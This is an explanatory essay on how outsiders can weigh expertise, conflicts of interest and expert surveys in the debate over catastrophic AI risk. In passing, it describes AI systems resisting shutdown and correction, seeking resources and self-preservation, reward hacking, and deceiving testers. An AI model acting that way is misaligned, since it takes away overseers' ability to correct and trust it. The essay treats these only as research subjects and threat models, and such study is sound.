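# Expertise, Funding and Credibility in the Debate over AI Risk

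## The dispute and how an outsider can judge it

In September 2026 several leading figures in the AI industry called for slower development because they feared a catastrophe, and members of the US administration responded by attacking them. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

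AI risk warnings are public claims that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. People who issue them are often accused of lacking the relevant expertise or of being paid to be alarmed. Sceptics, who hold that such warnings are unfounded, exaggerated or premature, face similar charges. These charges matter a good deal to most listeners, who cannot assess the technical claims themselves and so have to decide whom to believe.

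*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two main routes to disaster described in the warnings. The first is through accidents and human misuse. AI could, for instance, make it easier to design a chemical or biological weapon. In one experiment, researchers used a system built to find therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. In the second, which gets more attention in the literature, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The argument is roughly that developers cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and gather resources, since it achieves nothing once it stops. On this view, if the system can also improve its own abilities, it may quickly outstrip people, and attempts to correct it or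 shut it down would then fail.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) starts from that figure, and three of its five academic contributors answered no. Some of the disagreement may be about wording. Swoboda and colleagues found prominent people on both sides using "existential" interchangeably with milder terms, so a sceptic who calls extinction far-fetched and a scientist who fears a very bad pandemic may not be contradicting each other.

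### Who warns and who doubts

The people who warn about AI risk have different backgrounds. Some are academic scientists, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Some, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Others, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, do research at nonprofits. Others are philosophers or independent writers, notably Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the academic discussion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some are employees who resigned, such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. These groups overlap. Hinton, for example, also resigned from Google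 in 2023, mainly, he said, so that he could criticise the company freely.

Some of these people and organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and counts AI risk among its priorities. Trump's officials targeted the movement by name in 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large funder of AI safety work and has links to the movement. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

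The sceptics are at least as mixed, and they do not share a position. The machine-learning scientists Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, think the warnings are wrong about the technology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think AI is already harmful, and object that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to guide policy. Some investors and officials, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Sacks, fear that regulation will hold the industry back.

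Accusations about motive come from several sides. Sacks sees a network of organisations pushing an agenda. Gebru, who disagrees with him on most other issues, regards the extinction narrative as a diversion that suits the people who invest heavily in AI companies.

### Competence, honesty and truth

In disputes like this, people tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker is competent, whether the speaker is honest, and whether the claim is true.

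Competence here means relevant expertise, the knowledge or skill that makes a person more likely than an informed outsider to be right about the particular claim at issue. Someone can know a great deal about how neural networks learn but very little about how governments would respond to a dangerous one. Honesty requires more than not lying, because a conflict of interest can also affect what people say. A conflict of interest is a stake that could distort a person's judgement, whether or not it does. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that interests can make people's opinions less accurate even when they sincerely hold them. Competence and honesty determine credibility, which is how much a person's say-so should move a listener.

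Whether a claim about AI risk is true does not depend on who makes it. Proof that Amodei profits from alarm, or that Andreessen profits from calm, would lower that man's credibility but would not change how dangerous AI is. A lobbyist who has never read a technical paper can be right about AI when a competent and honest scientist is wrong.

### When a motive matters

A speaker's credibility matters more for testimony than for argument. A listener can examine an argument's premises and steps regardless of who makes it, but someone who gives testimony asks the listener to take a claim on trust. Goldman gives two examples of how much the speaker matters in testimony. In the first, a stranger in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and whether to believe it depends partly on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child. In the second,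 you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. When you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you have reason to doubt his description.

Answering an argument by pointing to its author's self-interest or bias is called a circumstantial ad hominem. Logic textbooks typically class it as a fallacy because, as David Hitchcock recounts in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, they take the personal attack to be irrelevant to the merits of the position. They are right about arguments, and the mistake is to treat an argument as testimony. When the speaker is testifying, motive is relevant. Feser (2023) gives the examples of a lawyer who tells the jury that a witness bears a grudge against the accused, and a buyer who remembers that the used-car salesman wants to sell the car. Suspicion about motive may also have a modest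 use against someone who is arguing. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, holds that it can properly raise a doubt about the other party's good faith, as long as the doubt stays provisional.

The paper by Swoboda and colleagues is a useful test case. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the paper is critical of the sceptics. Swoboda and colleagues dispute the claim that talk of extinction has driven up investment in AI. They say they find no evidence of this, and that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. A reader can judge that reply without knowing who employs Uuk. But his employer is relevant to whether the authors chose the strongest versions of the sceptics' arguments, because the reader partly relies on them to make that choice.

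Most real cases are mixed in this way. Goldman distinguishes exoteric statements, which an outsider can check, from esoteric ones, which only people inside the field can. The argument about runaway AI contains both. Anyone can think through the step that a system cannot reach its goal once it has stopped running. But most listeners take on trust any claim about whether current training methods could produce a system with stable goals of its own, or how fast such a system could improve itself. An attack on a speaker's motives may therefore give listeners a fair reason to trust the esoteric premises less, but it doesn't weaken the exoteric premises or the reasoning that connects the two.

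Even a fair attack on a speaker's credibility can show only that a statement should be set aside, not that it is false. Suppose a company head would call AI dangerous whether or not it was, because the claim makes the product sound powerful. Then the statement is not evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. People easily move from "he would say that anyway" to "so it must be false", and Yap warns in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to listeners who recognise that it is irrelevant.

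### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asked how a novice, without becoming an expert, could have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. He listed five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually cannot verify the arguments, but can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every piece of the other's evidence and the other never rebuts anything in return, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and he concedes that a skilled debater can fake it. The comparison is harder in the AI debate because the two sides have published in different places. Swoboda and colleagues observe that those who fear extinction have made their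 case in books and scholarly papers, while sceptics have mostly replied in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. That makes the sceptics' case harder to follow step by step, but not weaker.

On agreement, the natural thought is that more experts means more evidence. Goldman shows that this holds only if the experts are to some degree independent. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the fact that one expert believes it, and *Y* the fact that a second expert believes it too. The weight of their agreement depends on how much more probable it is if *H* is true than if *H* is false:

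$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The first fraction is the evidence from the first expert alone, and the second is what the other expert adds. If the second expert would follow the first just as readily when *H* is false, the second fraction equals 1 and the second expert's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose a listener gives *H* a 10% chance, then learns that an expert believes it. If that expert is twice as likely to believe *H* when it is true as when it is false, the chance rises to about 18%. A second expert who merely follows the first leaves it at 18%, but one who is also twice as likely to agree when *H* is true as when it is false raises it to about 31%.

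A person's agreement can add evidence even if it is not fully independent, as when someone hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none. But an outsider learns little from counting the names on either side of the AI dispute without knowing how those people came to their views. Researchers who share a teacher or a funder, or investors who mainly read one another, may provide less evidence than the same number of people who formed their views independently.

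Credentials are a kind of agreement too, since Goldman reads a degree or a prize as a sign that established people in the field approve of the holder's methods and basic beliefs. They help an outsider judge a dispute when only one side has them. They don't help at the highest level of this dispute, because Hinton and Bengio, who warn about AI risk, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with LeCun, who is sceptical.

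An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap gives a reader reason to treat the two groups differently, though it does not prove that the company-sponsored analyses were wrong, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Practitioners may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because they compete for money and recognition, and then every colleague a novice consults will confirm the overstatement. The suspicion applies equally to people who study AI risk for a living and people who build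 AI for a living.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best guide. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Only an astronomer can work out now that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has earned some trust. This test is hard to apply to AI risk because nobody can wait to find out whether the prediction of human extinction comes true. The record has to come from nearer-term predictions, and how much those bear on the prediction of extinction is open to dispute.

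### Whether lay people can use such tests

Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Ten years later the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more hopeful. She argued that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes, and she used climate change to demonstrate it. Her criteria fall under four heads:

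- **Expertise.** She ranks speakers from lay people, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field in question.
- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest count against a speaker, as do faked or cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** By this she means answering to other inquirers. Someone who evades peer review, or who repeats a claim after others have refuted it without ever replying to the refutation, fails the test.
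- **Consensus.** The listener looks for surveys of the literature, surveys of experts, and statements by leading scientific bodies.

The third test is the most distinctive, because a listener can often apply it without understanding the subject. Anderson imagines a person who says that no transitional fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of them leading to modern whales, and then repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can still see that the person has not answered the palaeontologist.

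She advises suspending judgement when there is no consensus. That may well be right for many listeners on AI risk, but suspending judgement about a danger is different from treating it as negligible. A legislator who has to vote on a bill this year will still act on some estimate of the risk.

Anderson also distinguishes people's ability to apply the criteria from their inclination to do so, and her evidence on inclination is discouraging. She describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted that author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors, with the same credentials, called the risk low, 51%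 of the first group and 86% of the second accepted them.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks the problem is more basic than disposition. In his view the criteria are sound, but it takes an expert to apply them in the cases where people most need help. Scientists routinely depend on one another's work, so only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. In long-running disputes, both sides usually have impressive credentials. Each accuses the other of having been bought, and a novice cannot easily measure whose incentives distort their judgment more. Levy says ordinary people do use these tests, but mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so those who start out trusting the wrong people will be led further astray.

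Levy's objection is serious, and the AI dispute fits his description uncomfortably well. It counts most against the hope that an outsider could use such criteria to decide which side is right. But Levy grants that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, and some of the information they require is public, such as who funds an organisation, what a person predicted ten years ago, and how a survey chose its respondents. Kahan's experiment also suggests a check that takes no technical knowledge, which is to ask whether a credential or a payment would count for as much if the speaker had reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Andreessen invests in AI companies and Amodei runs one, so a listener who holds this against only one of them needs a further reason for treating them differently.

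## Which expertise the warnings require

Credentials only count in relation to a particular claim. The warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe combines at least five claims, each requiring a different kind of knowledge.

- **Capability.** Systems more capable than people at most intellectual work may arrive soon. Machine-learning researchers know how current systems learn and where they fail. Predicting when the technology will reach a given point is a separate skill, which forecasters study in its own right.
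- **Goals.** These systems may pursue goals that nobody intended. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, study how this could happen and how to prevent it.
- **Control.** People may fail to notice the problem, or fail to stop the system once they do. Computer-security specialists know how intruders hide and how barriers fail. People who study accidents in aviation or nuclear power know how organisations come to overlook warning signs.
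- **Harm.** The result could be catastrophic. That depends on how hard it is to make and spread a dangerous pathogen, how well power grids and banks would withstand a cyberattack, and how much armed forces leave to software. Specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and military affairs know most about this.
- **Policy.** A given measure, such as licensing the largest AI projects or limiting them by treaty, would do more good than harm. Lawyers, economists and scholars of international relations know how such measures work and how companies and states get round them.

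The list applies to the fear that an AI system will escape control. Someone who worries only about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen can leave out the claim about goals, and needs more knowledge of biology and less of alignment theory.

Capability, goals, control and harm form a chain, because this kind of catastrophe happens only if all four claims hold. Let *C* be the arrival of highly capable systems, *G* their pursuit of unintended goals, *F* people's failure to stop them, and *H* a catastrophic result. The probability of the whole chain is

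$$P(C) \times P(G \mid C) \times P(F \mid C, G) \times P(H \mid C, G, F)$$

Suppose a machine-learning researcher could show that the first factor is 90%. The risk would be about 46% if each of the other three factors were 80%, but less than 1% if each were 20%. Expertise in machine learning would not enable the researcher to judge which figure is closer to the truth.

Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, has argued against the warnings that a doomsday scenario needs a long run of if-then steps, and that the failure of any one step prevents it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes him in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), but holds that there are endlessly many routes to a dangerous AI. If so, blocking one route leaves the others open, and the total risk is higher than the risk from any single route, though someone still has to estimate the probability of each step.

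Some people are expert in two of the five areas. Russell, for instance, has a long record in both machine learning and alignment. Nobody is expert in all five, and probably nobody could be, because the claim about harm alone involves virology, computer security and military planning, each of which can fill a career.

### Doing the work and speaking the language

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of specialist knowledge. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work competently, for example to train a neural network or culture a virus. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language, which a person can have without doing its practical work. *Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a definition by Collins in which people acquire this fluency by talking with practitioners.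 Contributory experts also have interactional expertise.

Collins says in Physics World that there would be no science without interactional expertise, because nobody in a big collaboration can have every technical skill the work needs. Interactional expertise is also the most that anyone could realistically hope to have across the whole AI warning. It is still a fairly demanding standard, because a person would have to spend time with virologists and security engineers, and years of following the debate online would not be enough. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper on the scheme, objects to softening the concept so that ordinary citizens could invoke it to intervene in the technical part of public decisions.

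A reviewer in American Scientist complained that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly the relevant one, but applies less well when many specialties compete. AI risk is the second kind of case. Taking the five claims separately removes some of the difficulty, since few people would dispute that virologists are the experts on viruses. But machine-learning researchers and alignment researchers still disagree about which of them understands the goals of future systems.

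### Trespassing and its excuses

*Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), examines experts who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack competence. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers ran studies and found no such effects. For Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well, both of which Pauling lacked in medicine.

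Trespassing is harder to spot when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. Whether AI could cause human extinction is at least as mixed, so anyone who answers with a confident yes or no is trespassing on someone else's field. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions from people who know that they lack some of the relevant evidence or skills, but he does not object to investigating such questions.

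He considers three excuses for trespassing, and thinks each is sound in principle but rarely available.

One excuse for ignoring another field is that it has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have skills he lacks, and he ignores them with good reason. Sceptics who call alignment research pseudoscience rely on this excuse, as do alignment researchers who treat the opinions of mainstream AI scientists as irrelevant. Ballantyne's warning to both groups is that recognising a worthless field is harder than declaring one worthless, because it usually requires learning a good deal about the field first.

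Another defence of trespassing is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive. Yampolskiy comes close to this when he argues that nothing could stop someone from deliberately designing a malevolent AI, and that this makes denial of the risk scientifically unsound. Ballantyne asks why the discussion goes on if an argument is conclusive. The answer is fairly plain in this case, because somebody's wish to build such a system does not establish the claims about capability and harm, namely that they could build it and how much damage it would do.

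The third excuse, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common, is that skills carry over from one field to another. Sometimes they do. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots when the experimenters changed the depth. But even a small change of setting can prevent people from applying what they know. In another experiment, participants who had solved one of two puzzles with the same underlying structure, one about medicine and one about warfare, failed to solve the other. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied it. Listeners can test the pianist's claim by hearing him play. Nobody can give a comparable demonstration on the question of human extinction, so a physicist or philosopher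 who trusts general cleverness to carry over has little evidence that it does.

A person can avoid the problem honestly by learning the other field, or by collaborating with people who know it and letting them test the answer, which Ballantyne likens to a right of way across someone's land. A person can also make a conditional claim. A security engineer can say "If a system had these abilities, it would be hard to contain" without taking a view on when such a system will exist. A disclaimer alone may not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness who goes beyond his field trespasses even if he says he is no longer speaking as an expert. A television interview has looser rules than a court, but viewers who hear a Nobel laureate estimate the odds of extinction will probably remember the prize better than the disclaimer.

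### Hinton, LeCun, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

These standards give mixed results for four of the best-known people in the debate.

Hinton and LeCun are contributory experts on capability. Hinton helped develop backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and LeCun pioneered a type of network that made computers much better at recognising images. Both can speak with authority about how today's systems learn and what they do badly. Neither has a comparable record in forecasting, and Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists was famously wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have not built leading AI systems. They may have gained interactional expertise from decades of talking to machine learning practitioners, but that is for practitioners to judge, and they disagree. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's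 writings with drawing them into the field. However, some established academics regard the regulars of LessWrong, the web forum he founded, as confident and ignorant.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are contributory experts in the theory of how AI systems would pursue goals. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work, and credits Bostrom with popularising the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips at everyone's expense. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also traces the field to them, and describes how a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned their philosophical concerns into technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Their expertise qualifies them to say what follows if someone builds a highly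 capable, goal-directed system, but not whether current training methods will produce one, which is partly an empirical question about neural networks.

Hinton and LeCun know more about the networks, but neither became known for studying the goals of trained systems. LeCun is confident that engineers will be able to build safe objectives into AI systems. He has designed enough systems to know what engineers can try, but he has much less basis for saying that it would work in systems far more capable than any they have tested. Hinton's fear that it would not work has the same weakness.

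On control, harm and policy, all four are closer to informed outsiders than to experts. Hinton spent a decade at Google and LeCun longer at Meta, so both have seen firsthand how large AI companies make decisions. Their experience is useful evidence about whether such companies would notice a problem, but it is not the same as having studied accidents. Bostrom has written about many kinds of catastrophic risk, and for almost two decades he directed an Oxford institute that also employed researchers on biological risk and AI governance, which gave him something like Ballantyne's right of way. Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the most powerful AI projects, with force as a last resort, and LeCun has argued against regulating AI research. Neither man's record gives much reason to defer to him on what governments should do.

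Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction therefore depends on four links in an argument, and his scientific reputation mainly supports one of them. The same is true of LeCun, who puts the chance below 1%.

### The wrong experts

Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the wrong people to ask about safety. They usually specialize in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, and knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. He compares them to an expert on cement, who need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He is also critical of commentators from outside computing, observing that in discussions of cancer people listen to oncologists and ignore lawyers and business executives.

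This is right as far as it goes, but it applies to more people than Yampolskiy intends. By the same reasoning, an AI safety researcher is the wrong expert on when powerful systems will arrive or how a pathogen would spread. The analogies also assume a mature field. Fire engineers learn from real fires, and oncologists have clinical trials. Alignment researchers can run experiments on present systems, but most of the warnings concern systems that do not exist yet.

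A further difficulty is that Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. For risks from superintelligent AI, he means the consensus of the AI safety community. But he also quotes a 2009 panel of the main American society for AI research, which reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. Although many AI researchers may have changed their minds since then, the example shows how much a consensus can depend on whom one counts as an expert.

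### Whether the field certifies itself

People who already worry about AI are more likely than others to go into AI safety. If they then become the recognised experts, their agreement that the danger is serious is weaker evidence for an outsider than it seems.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how this community forms and sustains itself by studying its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction describes an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job building language models, and reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings. They say this closely resembles a real path into the field. They argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that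 the community fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. They do not argue that this makes the claims false, but Goldman's point about independence applies to people who got their reading, career advice and idea of good research from the same place.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives the example of the AI Alignment Forum, an important venue for the field's research. To become a member, a writer has to win the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Transformer also reports that safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, their reasons for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

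Part of the reply is that the field had little choice. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", which left the work to people who took the worry seriously. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and mainstream machine-learning researchers also bypass journals for that reason. It is also normal for a field to attract people who think its subject is important. Most seismologists think earthquakes matter, but people don't distrust seismology for that reason, because earthquakes happen whatever seismologists believe and measurements can show that they are wrong.

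Alignment research has some of the same protection. When a paper reports that a model deceived its testers, another group with access to the model can repeat the experiment, but it is unclear how often anyone does. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their own limitations in substance. One person classified the papers in this pilot, and the sample was so small that the true share citing outside checks could be as high as about 28%. Because the pilot covered only alignment papers, it cannot show whether other AI researchers do better.

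The strength of the objection also depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and find it in tension with how many people in the field talk. Under this broad definition, Gebru's work on biased systems counts as AI safety, and AI safety experts are divided about extinction. If the field covers only catastrophic risk, concern about catastrophe is almost a requirement for joining it. Anyone who says that "AI safety experts agree" should therefore specify which group they mean.

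The critics have a community of their own. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and the consolidation of power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who believe that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. If a shared outlook is a reason to discount agreement among safety researchers, the same applies to their critics.

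### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Yampolskiy thinks many sceptics are simply unaware of the literature. Severin Field tested a similar claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field had a fellowship from ERA, a Cambridge programme that also supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. He acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

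Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and many did not know the safety terms. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field drew from interviews with AI researchers and grouped with the help of Yampolskiy's list of objections.

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
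|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to evaluate and control systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to adopt the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

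The abstract of Field's paper says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Recognising a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing the idea. About 43% of these experts were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, which many of them presumably do routinely. And 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, as instrumental convergence predicts, though far fewer knew the term.

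Respondents who were less familiar with the safety terms tended to be less concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The more familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of this size means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms.

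Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. This is plausible for certain beliefs. For example, the argument that a capable system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off is not obvious, and someone who has never encountered it may well assume that having an off switch removes the risk.

The opposite reading is that concern leads to study. People who find the danger credible would read about it and learn the vocabulary, while people who find it silly would stop early. Similarly, the people who know the most astrological terms are presumably the likeliest to believe in astrology. The safety researchers in Field's sample may account for much of the pattern. They knew the safety terms best and agreed least that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for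 academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Their average scores on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. In a sample of this size, seven such people could produce much of a correlation as small as −0.23.

Field's survey also included a small experiment to test whether the arguments change minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little for Field to claim an effect. This result does not clearly support the view that knowledge causes concern, but it hardly refutes it, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past that stage. A better test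 would measure people's concern before they first encountered the arguments and again after they had studied them properly.

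## What surveys and signed statements show

Both sides of the dispute claim that most experts agree with them, and both can cite a survey. They were already doing so in MIT Technology Review in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had asked fellows of the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

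In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2016) pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried, although he was well known for his concern about AI. They preferred a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had cited. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". We can infer little about extinction from that figure either, because it combines a fairly mild outcome with a terrible one.

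The two sets of answers are compatible, because a researcher could expect superintelligence after 2041 and still think it dangerous. Etzioni asked when it would come and Bostrom asked how good or bad it would be, but people on each side used the answers as evidence of how worried the experts were.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace and her colleagues invite every author they can reach from leading publication venues. They started with two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and expanded to six venues in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation does not mention risk, and respondents are paid about $50.

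*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before most of the recent advances and incidents. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

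| Answers from | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence here means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

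Since 2022 the main question has been how likely it is that future AI progress will wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. Some respondents, chosen at random, get a version limited to the next 100 years, and others get one about the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. A separate question covers the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst of five outcomes.

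Answers varied widely around the median. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 data the mean answer to the main question was 18.3%, above the median of 10%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but that probably overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answers. The mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 mean of 16.2% for the same question.

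### What the wording changes

Grace and her colleagues deliberately ask about some topics in several ways, and the answers can differ greatly. In 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but the corresponding year for every occupation being fully automatable was 2098. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be 56 years later than the first. The journal version by Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues reports an even larger gap in 2023, between 2047 and 2116.

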